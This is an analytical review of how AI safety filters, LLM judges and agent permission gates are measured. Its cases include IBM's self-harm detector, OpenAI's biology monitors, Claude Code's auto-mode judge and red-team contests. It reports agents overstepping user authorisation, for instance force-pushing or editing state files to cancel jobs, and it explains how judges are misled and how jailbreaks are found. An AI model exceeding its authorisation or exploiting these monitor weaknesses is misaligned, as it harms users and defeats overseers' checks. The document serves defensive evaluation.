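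Those experiments used small models or models from 2025, and the last one wasn't about safety. *Jagged Judges* is the best evidence on newer judges. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks that include harmful and toxic text. The team repeated each judgement, added a random string to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, these changes altered 2% of verdicts from Claude 4.6 Opus and 9% from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, with the other models in between. The team had picked items that were likely to be hard to judge, so the rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower.

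A judge that gives the same verdict each time it is asked may still change it when challenged. When the team challenged a verdict once, for instance by expressing doubt or citing an expert, GPT-5 changed it 32% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent when the same question was repeated, but the fourth easiest to persuade to change its verdict when the pressure continued over ten turns. Where correct labels existed, most of these changes were for the worse. A judge might face this pressure if it lets an agent argue its case, but a filter that returns a verdict and ends the exchange doesn't.

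There is little published evidence on how often the strongest models of 2026 agree with people about harm in real traffic. Consistent judgments on difficult items can't substitute for that evidence.

Rerunning a judge on the same day also can't reveal a later change to the model behind it, and none of these experiments measured the effect of such an update. An operator can watch for updates by regularly rerunning the judge on a stored set of labelled cases, but has to know how many verdicts normally change between runs. If 6% usually change, a 6% change next month doesn't indicate an update.

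### Errors that repetition can reduce

Taking the majority of several independent runs makes an LLM judge more likely to return the verdict it already gives most often, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge is correct on a borderline request 80% of the time, the majority of three runs is correct 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. If it is correct on a request only 20% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 94% of the time.

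In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. Random error increased the typical spread of an answer's scores from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the answers equally well at every temperature.

Repetition helped less in school grading. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, ran an open Qwen model ten times on each pupil's answer to a science question and accepted a grade only when enough runs agreed. Accuracy on right-or-wrong grading rose from 77.4% under the loosest rule to 81.1% under the strictest, which in effect required all ten runs to agree and left 14% of answers for a person to grade. Nearly a fifth of the unanimous grades were still wrong, and more runs would not have corrected them.

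Random error also helps a blocked user who tries again. If a judge blocks a harmful request 80% of the time, a user who sends it five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once. Running the judge five times on each attempt and taking the majority verdict lowers this to 26%. An operator could also store the first verdict and apply it to identical requests without running the judge again, but a reworded request would get a new verdict.

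### A policy the judge already holds

Judges trained on similar ideas of harm may also make the same mistakes when an operator's policy differs from those ideas. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three guard models. The researchers are from Oxford and Cohere, and Cohere made three of the 13 models.

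Their main test set has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. People had labelled each prompt by type of harm and severity, so the team could work out the correct verdict under any policy built from those labels. The original policy allowed neutral information on sensitive topics. One variant allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on those topics.

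The policy variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the policy barely changed their accuracy under the original rules. So a judge may score well on a standard test without using its written policy. An operator would discover this only by testing cases where the policy departs from common practice.

Most of the judges could follow unusual instructions. When a policy declared only ball sports unsafe, they classified texts about sports and school subjects correctly. But the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of the dangerous texts that this policy allowed. Some makers may want a judge to resist such instructions, but that resistance causes false alarms for an operator whose users write crime novels.

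When the team described the same rules as sorting texts into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges followed the changed policies more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. Operators can try this relabelling with little effort. Judges may also be more flexible than these results suggest. Alloula and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues (2026), who found that some judges adapted when a strict policy became lenient, although that study covered only four judges and one such change.

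Gaps in an LLM judge's knowledge are easier to correct than a fixed definition of harm. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations had little negative effect. On the multilingual prompts, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the regional terms.

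### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can cancel out biases that differ between its members. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude and Llama favoured opposite positions in a pair of answers. The majority vote was much less sensitive to wording and order than most single judges. But apologies still affected its verdicts, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, slightly less than Llama 3 alone.

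Panels do much worse when their members share a bias. Schwinn and colleagues measured how accurate each of their four judges was on answers that the other three had misjudged. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on these answers, and another fell from 59% to 30%. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy on these answers would have matched their overall accuracy. Some of the drop may come from wrong human labels, because judges that read those answers correctly are all marked wrong. Averaging the four judges' scores didn't clearly bring them into line with human grades, and for several types of request the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

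Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority on a panel was the best easily obtained predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure. Operators can therefore use split votes to choose cases for human review, but they also need people to read a random sample of the unanimous cases, because judges can all make the same mistake.

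## Reports from systems in live use

IBM researchers trained a self-harm detector that classified 97% of its test posts correctly. The detector is part of OneShield, IBM's guardrail system. But on logs from IBM's internal use of language models, it caught only about one harmful text in three, and most of its alarms were false. Zhang and Ren (2025), both then at IBM, describe the failure and their fix in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*.

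### IBM's self-harm detector

Zhang and Ren took their training data from 40,000 Reddit posts and kept a tenth of the posts for testing. They counted posts from SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts, as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. To see how the detector performed in use, they had five people label logged prompts and answers, kept only the texts on which all five agreed, and drew 20,000 of these at random.

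| | Reddit test posts | IBM logs, original detector | IBM logs, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96% | 36% | 93% |
| Precision | 98% | 30% | 82% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.09% |

These rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 logged texts concerned self-harm. The original detector caught 32 of them and wrongly flagged 74 others.

Seven in ten of the detector's alarms were false, so Zhang and Ren's claim that false refusals make guardrails like this one "almost unusable" is fair as a description of the alarms. But the detector flagged only 1 in 270 harmless texts, a lower rate than in its own test. Precision fell because self-harm made up about half of the test posts but only 0.45% of the logs. If recall and the false-alarm rate had both stayed at their test values, precision on the logs would have been about 20%, below the 30% the team measured, so the rarity of self-harm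 explains the whole fall in precision. It can't explain the fall in recall, and the 57 missed texts are a more serious failure than the false alarms.

One of the two causes Zhang and Ren proposed was that language models write differently from people. To test this, they had a small model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-alarm rate barely changed (1.8% to 1.9%). So rewording can hide self-harm from the detector, but it doesn't cause false alarms.

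The paraphrases may exaggerate the effect. More than 98% of them scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity to the original, where 1 means the same, but one of the two published examples leaves out the sentence in which the writer mentions feeling alone. A reworded Reddit post also only loosely resembles what an assistant would write.

The other proposed cause was that people use language models for far more subjects than the two forums cover. To test this explanation and reduce the false alarms, the team ran the original detector on logs, had people check everything it flagged, and collected the false alarms. After removing duplicates and checking for variety, they added these texts to the training data as a third class, "neutral". The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 harmful texts and raised 18 false alarms instead of 74. A simpler version, trained only on the SuicideWatch posts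 and the collected false alarms, caught 85 and raised 28 false alarms.

This is close to what the experiments on changed inputs lacked, a test where a team tunes a filter on a company's own traffic and then measures it on later traffic. But Zhang and Ren don't say whether the test logs were later than the training logs, or even whether they kept the two apart. They also don't explain why recall rose so much when the only new examples were harmless. If some of the test texts were also in the training data, part of the improvement would come from memorization.

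Smaller operators may struggle to copy the remedy. A set of 40,000 texts split equally into three classes would need about 13,000 false alarms. At its false-alarm rate on the logs, the original detector would have to process about 3.6 million texts to produce that many.

The team also tried the detectors on 6,000 user submissions, each with a background passage, a question and an answer. The original detector's recall ranged from 0% on the passages to 63% on the answers. But each part contained fewer than 20 harmful items, so these figures add little to the evidence from the logs.

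On two public datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but low precision and recall. Zhang and Ren partly blame the labels. One ToxicChat prompt asks for ways to encourage a wife who wants to weigh more than 600 pounds. The dataset labels it as self-harm, which they consider an error. But their own definition of self-harm covers any deliberate behaviour that physically harms oneself, and includes eating disorders as an example, so one could argue that the label is correct.

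*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose filters in mental health products often can't distinguish what people disclose during therapy from a real crisis. A detector trained on a suicide forum would probably have the same problem, because people in both situations describe the same feelings.

### OpenAI's two-level biology monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report published with an agent that browses the web and runs code, describes a two-stage cascade meant to keep the agent from helping with biological weapons. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which part of OpenAI's list of biological threats it falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it. The cascade checks every user message, tool call and final answer.

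The first stage checks whether a request is about biology, not whether it is harmful. If it mistakes a cookery question for biology, the only consequence is a second check by the reasoning model, but a harmful request that it doesn't recognise as biology never reaches that model.

OpenAI reports 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision for the topic classifier, and 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision for the reasoning monitor. These figures don't measure how much dangerous biology the system catches in use. OpenAI tested the classifier on text chosen to represent real traffic, with "synthetic" labels, which presumably means a model supplied them. It then picked a threshold that gave at least 95% recall, so the 96.0% is partly a result of that choice.

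OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of it. Biology experts labelled the set by hand. Ordinary dangerous requests should be easier to catch, but the test can't include jailbreaks that nobody had yet discovered, which might be harder.

The share of dangerous requests that the cascade catches can't be found by multiplying the two recall figures, which gives 80%. The 96% refers to all biology, most of it harmless, and someone seeking a weapon has a reason to disguise the subject. The precision figures can't be applied directly to live use either, since OpenAI doesn't give the share of harmful items in the hard test. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. A biology student's homework is unlike the borderline cases in the test, so that rate can't be assumed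 to apply to it.

OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to get higher recall. It also argues that building a weapon would take weeks or months of persistent questions, so the monitors would have many chances to catch a user and OpenAI would have time to ban the account. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, so these repeated chances add less protection than they seem to.

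A month later, OpenAI put the same monitors on all traffic to the reasoning versions of GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card repeats the recall figures and says the company did not retest the monitors because they were the same models. But the answers they checked came from a different main model, and some of the requests now came from outside developers' products. Experiments with other filters have found that either kind of change can alter the error rate. Outside teams attacked the combined safeguards before the release, but finding a jailbreak doesn't measure recall on ordinary traffic.

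System cards generally contain few results from live use. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.5 card that the results are from offline evaluations unless it says otherwise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to live traffic by using real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation and used an automatic grader to check the results. It estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, its largest model, would break the harassment policy. The figures are about 20 for mental health and 70 for sexual content. These rates are for the model's answers before any filtering.

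Such figures are useful as base rates. At the harassment rate, the filter in the worked case would have a precision below 1%. The estimates are also uncertain, because when violations are this rare, a few false positives can make up much of the count. A grader that wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 20,000 would produce 5 of the 8.6 violations per 100,000 answers, and OpenAI warns that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviour.

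GPT-5.6's newer safeguards also include probes on Sol and the mid-sized model that can stop an answer while the model is writing it. According to OpenAI, its filters for cyberattacks block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless work, so this figure doesn't measure recall. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience and lets blocked users retry on a less capable model.

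Other operators use the same two-stage arrangement. SoftwareSeni describes a crisis check in the chatbot Ash, in which a fast model looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and an LLM verifies what it finds. Researchers audited that system on 20,000 real conversations.

### What the judge in Claude Code reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked permission before each action, and users accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, an LLM judge decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that from version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. In October Anthropic said that most of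 its other Claude apps would follow.

Many actions never reach the judge. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, since this changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers normally keep a history of those files and can undo a bad edit. The judge decides on the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run anything.

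The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the judge to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool outputs because they may contain an attacker's instructions; a separate probe checks for those. Without the tool outputs, the judge can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, for example, the judge can't determine whether a search returned that name or the agent made it up.

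When Anthropic also showed the judge the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the judge did worse on a test of dangerous actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

The policy has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to unknown services, and a short list of exceptions. Users can adapt both. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a user who asks it to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) hasn't authorised it to delete a whole batch of them.

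Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the judge reads the transcript and outputs yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the output is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, the same model reads the transcript again and reasons in writing before it decides, so only a small share of actions go through the reasoning stage.

A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, so low precision is much easier to tolerate than in a chat filter that refuses a user's request.

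### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026 Anthropic reported error rates after each stage, with the judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about 1 in 9 of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged, and 1 in 25 of the synthetic leaks. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage spares users about 800 false alarms and lets through roughly one more dangerous action.

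The two stages mostly didn't repeat each other's false alarms, even though both use the same model and the same transcript. The first stage is instructed to be too strict, and the model can clear many of that stage's false alarms once it is allowed to reason.

The 17% is uncertain. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and the cases exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that skip the judge. If half of the calls skip it, the false-alarm rate among the actions it judges is 0.8%.

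In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly recognised the danger but found something in the session that looked like permission, and didn't check whether it covered the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, the user approved something similar earlier, and the judge treats that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic says that it tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

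A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't help with this error, because a force-push that one user wanted can be a disaster for another. The judge has to infer what a short instruction authorizes, and colleagues might disagree about that too.

Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but it may be worse for someone who carefully read every request. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful review on critical systems.

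Some customers limit when they use auto mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who switches out of it when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands in their settings, so blocking them doesn't depend on the judge. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but their caution is informative because it runs counter to the sales pitch.

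### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues report a far higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), which they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The tasks involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored build files. They varied how precisely the user named the target, how many things the action could affect, and whether the setting was low-risk or shared with others.

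The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 and let 115 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%).

Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which the judge does not check. The published rates imply that these edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. When the command-line tool it needed was missing, the agent often edited files instead. For instance, it might try to cancel a job by changing the file that recorded the job's state. On the deletion tasks, where this happened most, the miss rate was 93%. Anthropic assumes that edits are easy to undo, which is true for source code but less so for files that control something that is running.

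The gap still seems to be open. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later study of approval systems, ran auto mode in version 2.1.288 and notes that file operations already allowed in the working folder skip the judge.

Edits that the judge never checked account for less than half of the misses. Of the 160 actions it did check, Ji and colleagues found that it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones (a miss rate of 70%) and 32% of the authorised ones (the false-alarm rate). Its verdicts on these tasks therefore carried almost no information about whether the user had given permission. A stricter judge would have blocked more authorised actions as well as more unauthorised ones.

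The judge apparently relied on how alarming an action looked. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94% of the unauthorised actions in the tasks with the narrowest reach and 78% in those with the widest. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9% in a low-risk setting to 35% in a high-risk one. The judge therefore tended to allow a precise deletion of the wrong branch, and was more likely to block authorised work in a sensitive environment.

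Claude Opus assigned the labels, and people checked them. Because the tasks were built to be ambiguous, some labels are surely open to dispute, and a stricter or looser reading of the instructions would change the miss rate. The 253 actions also come from variations on only four kinds of task, so the interval of 74% to 87% describes the estimate's precision only for tasks of those kinds.

### The comparison with human reviewers

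In a test run for Anthropic, people missed more dangerous commands than auto mode did. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

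The commands that auto mode blocked and those that testers refused overlapped heavily. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but several features of the study favoured the judge. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. The planted commands were obvious and nobody had asked for them, so the study didn't test cases of partial consent, which cause most of the judge's known misses. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rates from the study, although a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The company was also testing its own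 product shortly before making it the default. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Real users may not be much more attentive. Anthropic says users now approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because nearly all requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve even more. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is better evidence that people stop reading.

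Many users had also stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and nearly half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let almost any command run without a permission request. For these users, the miss rate without auto mode would be close to 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

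This comparison has no planted commands, but users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as the engineer at Gusto does, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

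### How the figures fit together

Auto mode's published miss rates run from about 6% to 81%. The table arranges them from lowest to highest.

| Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Who measured | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | Anthropic, with a vendor | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions by employees' agents | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
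| Ambiguous tasks, actions the judge saw | Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% |

The order largely follows how much the user seemed to have agreed to. Users don't ask an agent to leak credentials or run an obviously destructive command, so the judge only has to recognise the danger. In the real cases, the user had usually asked for something close to what the agent did, and every task in the stress test was of this kind. If Anthropic is right that the judge mistakes partial consent for authorisation, it would probably do badly on that test. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

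The numbers are compatible. A judge that misses 5.7% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones would miss about 17% overall if roughly one in six dangerous actions were ambiguous. Nobody has measured the true share, and it must vary between teams that write detailed instructions and teams that write vague ones such as "clean this up".

The false-alarm rates of 0.4% and 32% differ for the same reason: most of the 10,000 real calls were routine, while the harmless actions in the stress test closely resembled forbidden ones. The versions of the judge also differ. Since the spring, Anthropic has given it more context, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This should help it recognise how much damage an action could do, but it doesn't show what the user meant.

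## Tests with a deliberate attacker

In ordinary use, auto mode's judge mostly has to catch the mistakes of an agent that is trying to help. But an attacker chooses what a filter reads, notices what it blocks, and tries something else. The filter's average accuracy then poorly predicts how well it protects, because the attacker will look for the inputs it handles worst and keep using them.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a large collection of attack prompts. If its errors are random, so that every prompt has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. If its errors are systematic, a blocked prompt will be blocked again, but a prompt that gets through once will get through every time, for anyone who copies it. For an operator facing determined attackers, the 99% block rate matters less than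 how much work it takes to find a prompt that gets through and how long that prompt keeps working.

A fixed test runs a stored list of attacks against a filter and counts the successes. It is easy to run and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of the same filter. But its attacks don't adapt to the filter, and the filter's maker may have trained on similar ones. In an adaptive test, people or programs attack the filter and change their approach when it blocks them. One success shows that the filter can be bypassed. If all the attacks fail, a more skilled or longer attempt might still succeed, so the result means little unless it is reported with the attackers' number, skill, access and hours.

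### Answers altered to mislead a judge

Eiras and colleagues at the company Dynamo AI ran a small fixed test on four judges made by other organisations. They took 100 answers from JailbreakBench, half of which people had labelled harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with no attempt to hide anything. People then relabelled the rewritten answers, and at least 99% of the new labels matched the old ones.

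In a second experiment, the researchers altered the original answers in three ways meant to mislead a judge, but kept the harmful content. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge missed, calculated from the published miss rates.

| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as a story | Most damaging deliberate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 25 | 35 | 45 |
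| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 50 |

Retelling the answers as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 24 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers than before, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9 of the 50 harmless answers. Rewriting the answers as bulleted lists changed little for any judge. A product whose assistant often writes fiction could lose some of its protection without anyone attacking it.

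WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers (93%), so an operator choosing by benchmark score would have picked it. Under attack it was the worst, and classified all 100 answers as safe. The HarmBench classifier came third on the originals but held up best against the three deliberate changes. It still missed 47 of 50 when the team made one of the changes stronger.

Eiras and colleagues edited the answers directly, which a user of a chat product can't do. A real attacker would have to word a request so that the main model produced the misleading answer. The researchers think this is very likely possible with some models, but they didn't try it. Their test may also understate the danger, because they used the same changes on every judge instead of refining them for each one. The test included only 50 harmful answers, so each counts for two percentage points, and the collapse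 of WildGuard is much better established than the smaller differences.

The four judges were all trained for safety work, but general-purpose judges aren't necessarily harder to fool. The simplest of the three changes barely affected the specialised judges but fooled a small general-purpose one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attack methods on models that grade translations, code and reasoning. It found that robustness depended heavily on both the judge model and the wording of its instructions, and that reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

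### A contest with prizes

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters it built to withstand attackers who adapt. One filter checks requests and another checks answers. Anthropic listed kinds of content that were allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and kinds that were forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas, and had Claude generate training examples of each. It then added translations of the examples and versions that imitated known jailbreaks. To limit false alarms, it also trained the filters on harmless requests that a contractor had written.

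Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across a whole list of forbidden requests. In this case, the list had ten questions and the reward was up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none of them succeeded. (Anthropic counted only people who had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times.)

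The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Any figure for resistance to attack should be reported with the false-alarm rate of the same version of the filter.

Anthropic then built a cheaper and less strict version and tested it on a fixed set of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This wasn't statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or noticeably larger. For a product with a million requests a day, an increase of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%, an increase that a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++,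 later reduced.

The 4.4% comes from attacks that weren't adapted to the filters, and about 440 of the prompts still worked. Anthropic relied on tests of this kind when it claimed that the new version was about as robust as the prototype. The company ran a stronger test in February 2025, when it put a guarded model online for a week and let anyone attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

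The 339 participants who passed at least one question held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Treating four winners in 300,000 chats as a miss rate would overstate the protection, because most of those chats were steps in a search, and a person who finds a universal jailbreak no longer needs to search. The 3,700 hours are more informative, because they roughly measure how much effort it took a motivated crowd to find one.

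Anthropic points out that two features of the demo made it easier than attacking a real product. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in live use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Other features helped the defence, since real attackers can take longer than a week and have no reason to report what they find.

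An LLM judge graded the submissions and made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that a better grading setup would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. The company regraded the attempts of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI models, attacks the safeguards of leading models in partnership with their makers. It reports how long its experts work to break the safeguards instead of the share of attacks blocked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

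The institute's experts attacked two unnamed systems, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. Breaking the first took 10 minutes and relied on a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, including filters such as Anthropic's, and to the effort companies now put into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks.

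Two systems are too few to show a trend, and they may come from different companies. The institute says that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A filter for one kind of harm leaves the others with whatever protection the model already had, so operators worried about fraud can't rely on a model's record on biology.

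Some products now have stronger defences, at least against cyber misuse. In 2026, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

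Several differences could explain why the institute needed only seven hours while Anthropic's contestants spent 3,000 hours without success. The 3,000 hours were spread over 183 people, an average of 16 hours each, and few of them can have had as much practice as the institute's staff. The systems and the standards of success also differed. Anthropic required a single method to get detailed answers to all ten questions, while the institute looked for a high rate of compliance. Expert hours can therefore be compared only within one team's tests, and even there the team gets better with practice.

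A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack in a public contest on attacking agents. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute adds that a better main model can be easier to attack if it understands text that a weaker filter can't. An operator who upgrades the main model may therefore have to upgrade the filter too.

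The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But seven hours is one working day, and the next user can reuse a finished jailbreak with almost no effort until the company repairs the weakness. The institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay, rather than prevent, the spread of dangerous abilities, and that others can use the delay to prepare.

### Attacks on auto mode

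The most recent tests are of agents, where the attacker may not be the user. In 2026, Anthropic had two outside organisations attack auto mode and published the results itself.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

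On these unseen attacks, the judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks together fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic concludes that the repair generalises to new attacks, and the unseen set supports this, since a judge that had only learned to recognise the shared examples would not have improved on it. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so the overall improvement would not depend much on the shared attacks.

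But Anthropic doesn't report that Apollo developed new attacks against the strengthened judge. The 7% therefore seems to cover only fixed attacks, and a person who studied the new version could probably get more past it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used or how many more harmless actions the new version blocks. It warns that 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

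Limits on repeated attempts may matter as much as the miss rate, because a hijacked agent can keep trying. Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row, partly as a defence against this. Operators of chat products can similarly suspend accounts that repeatedly set off a filter.

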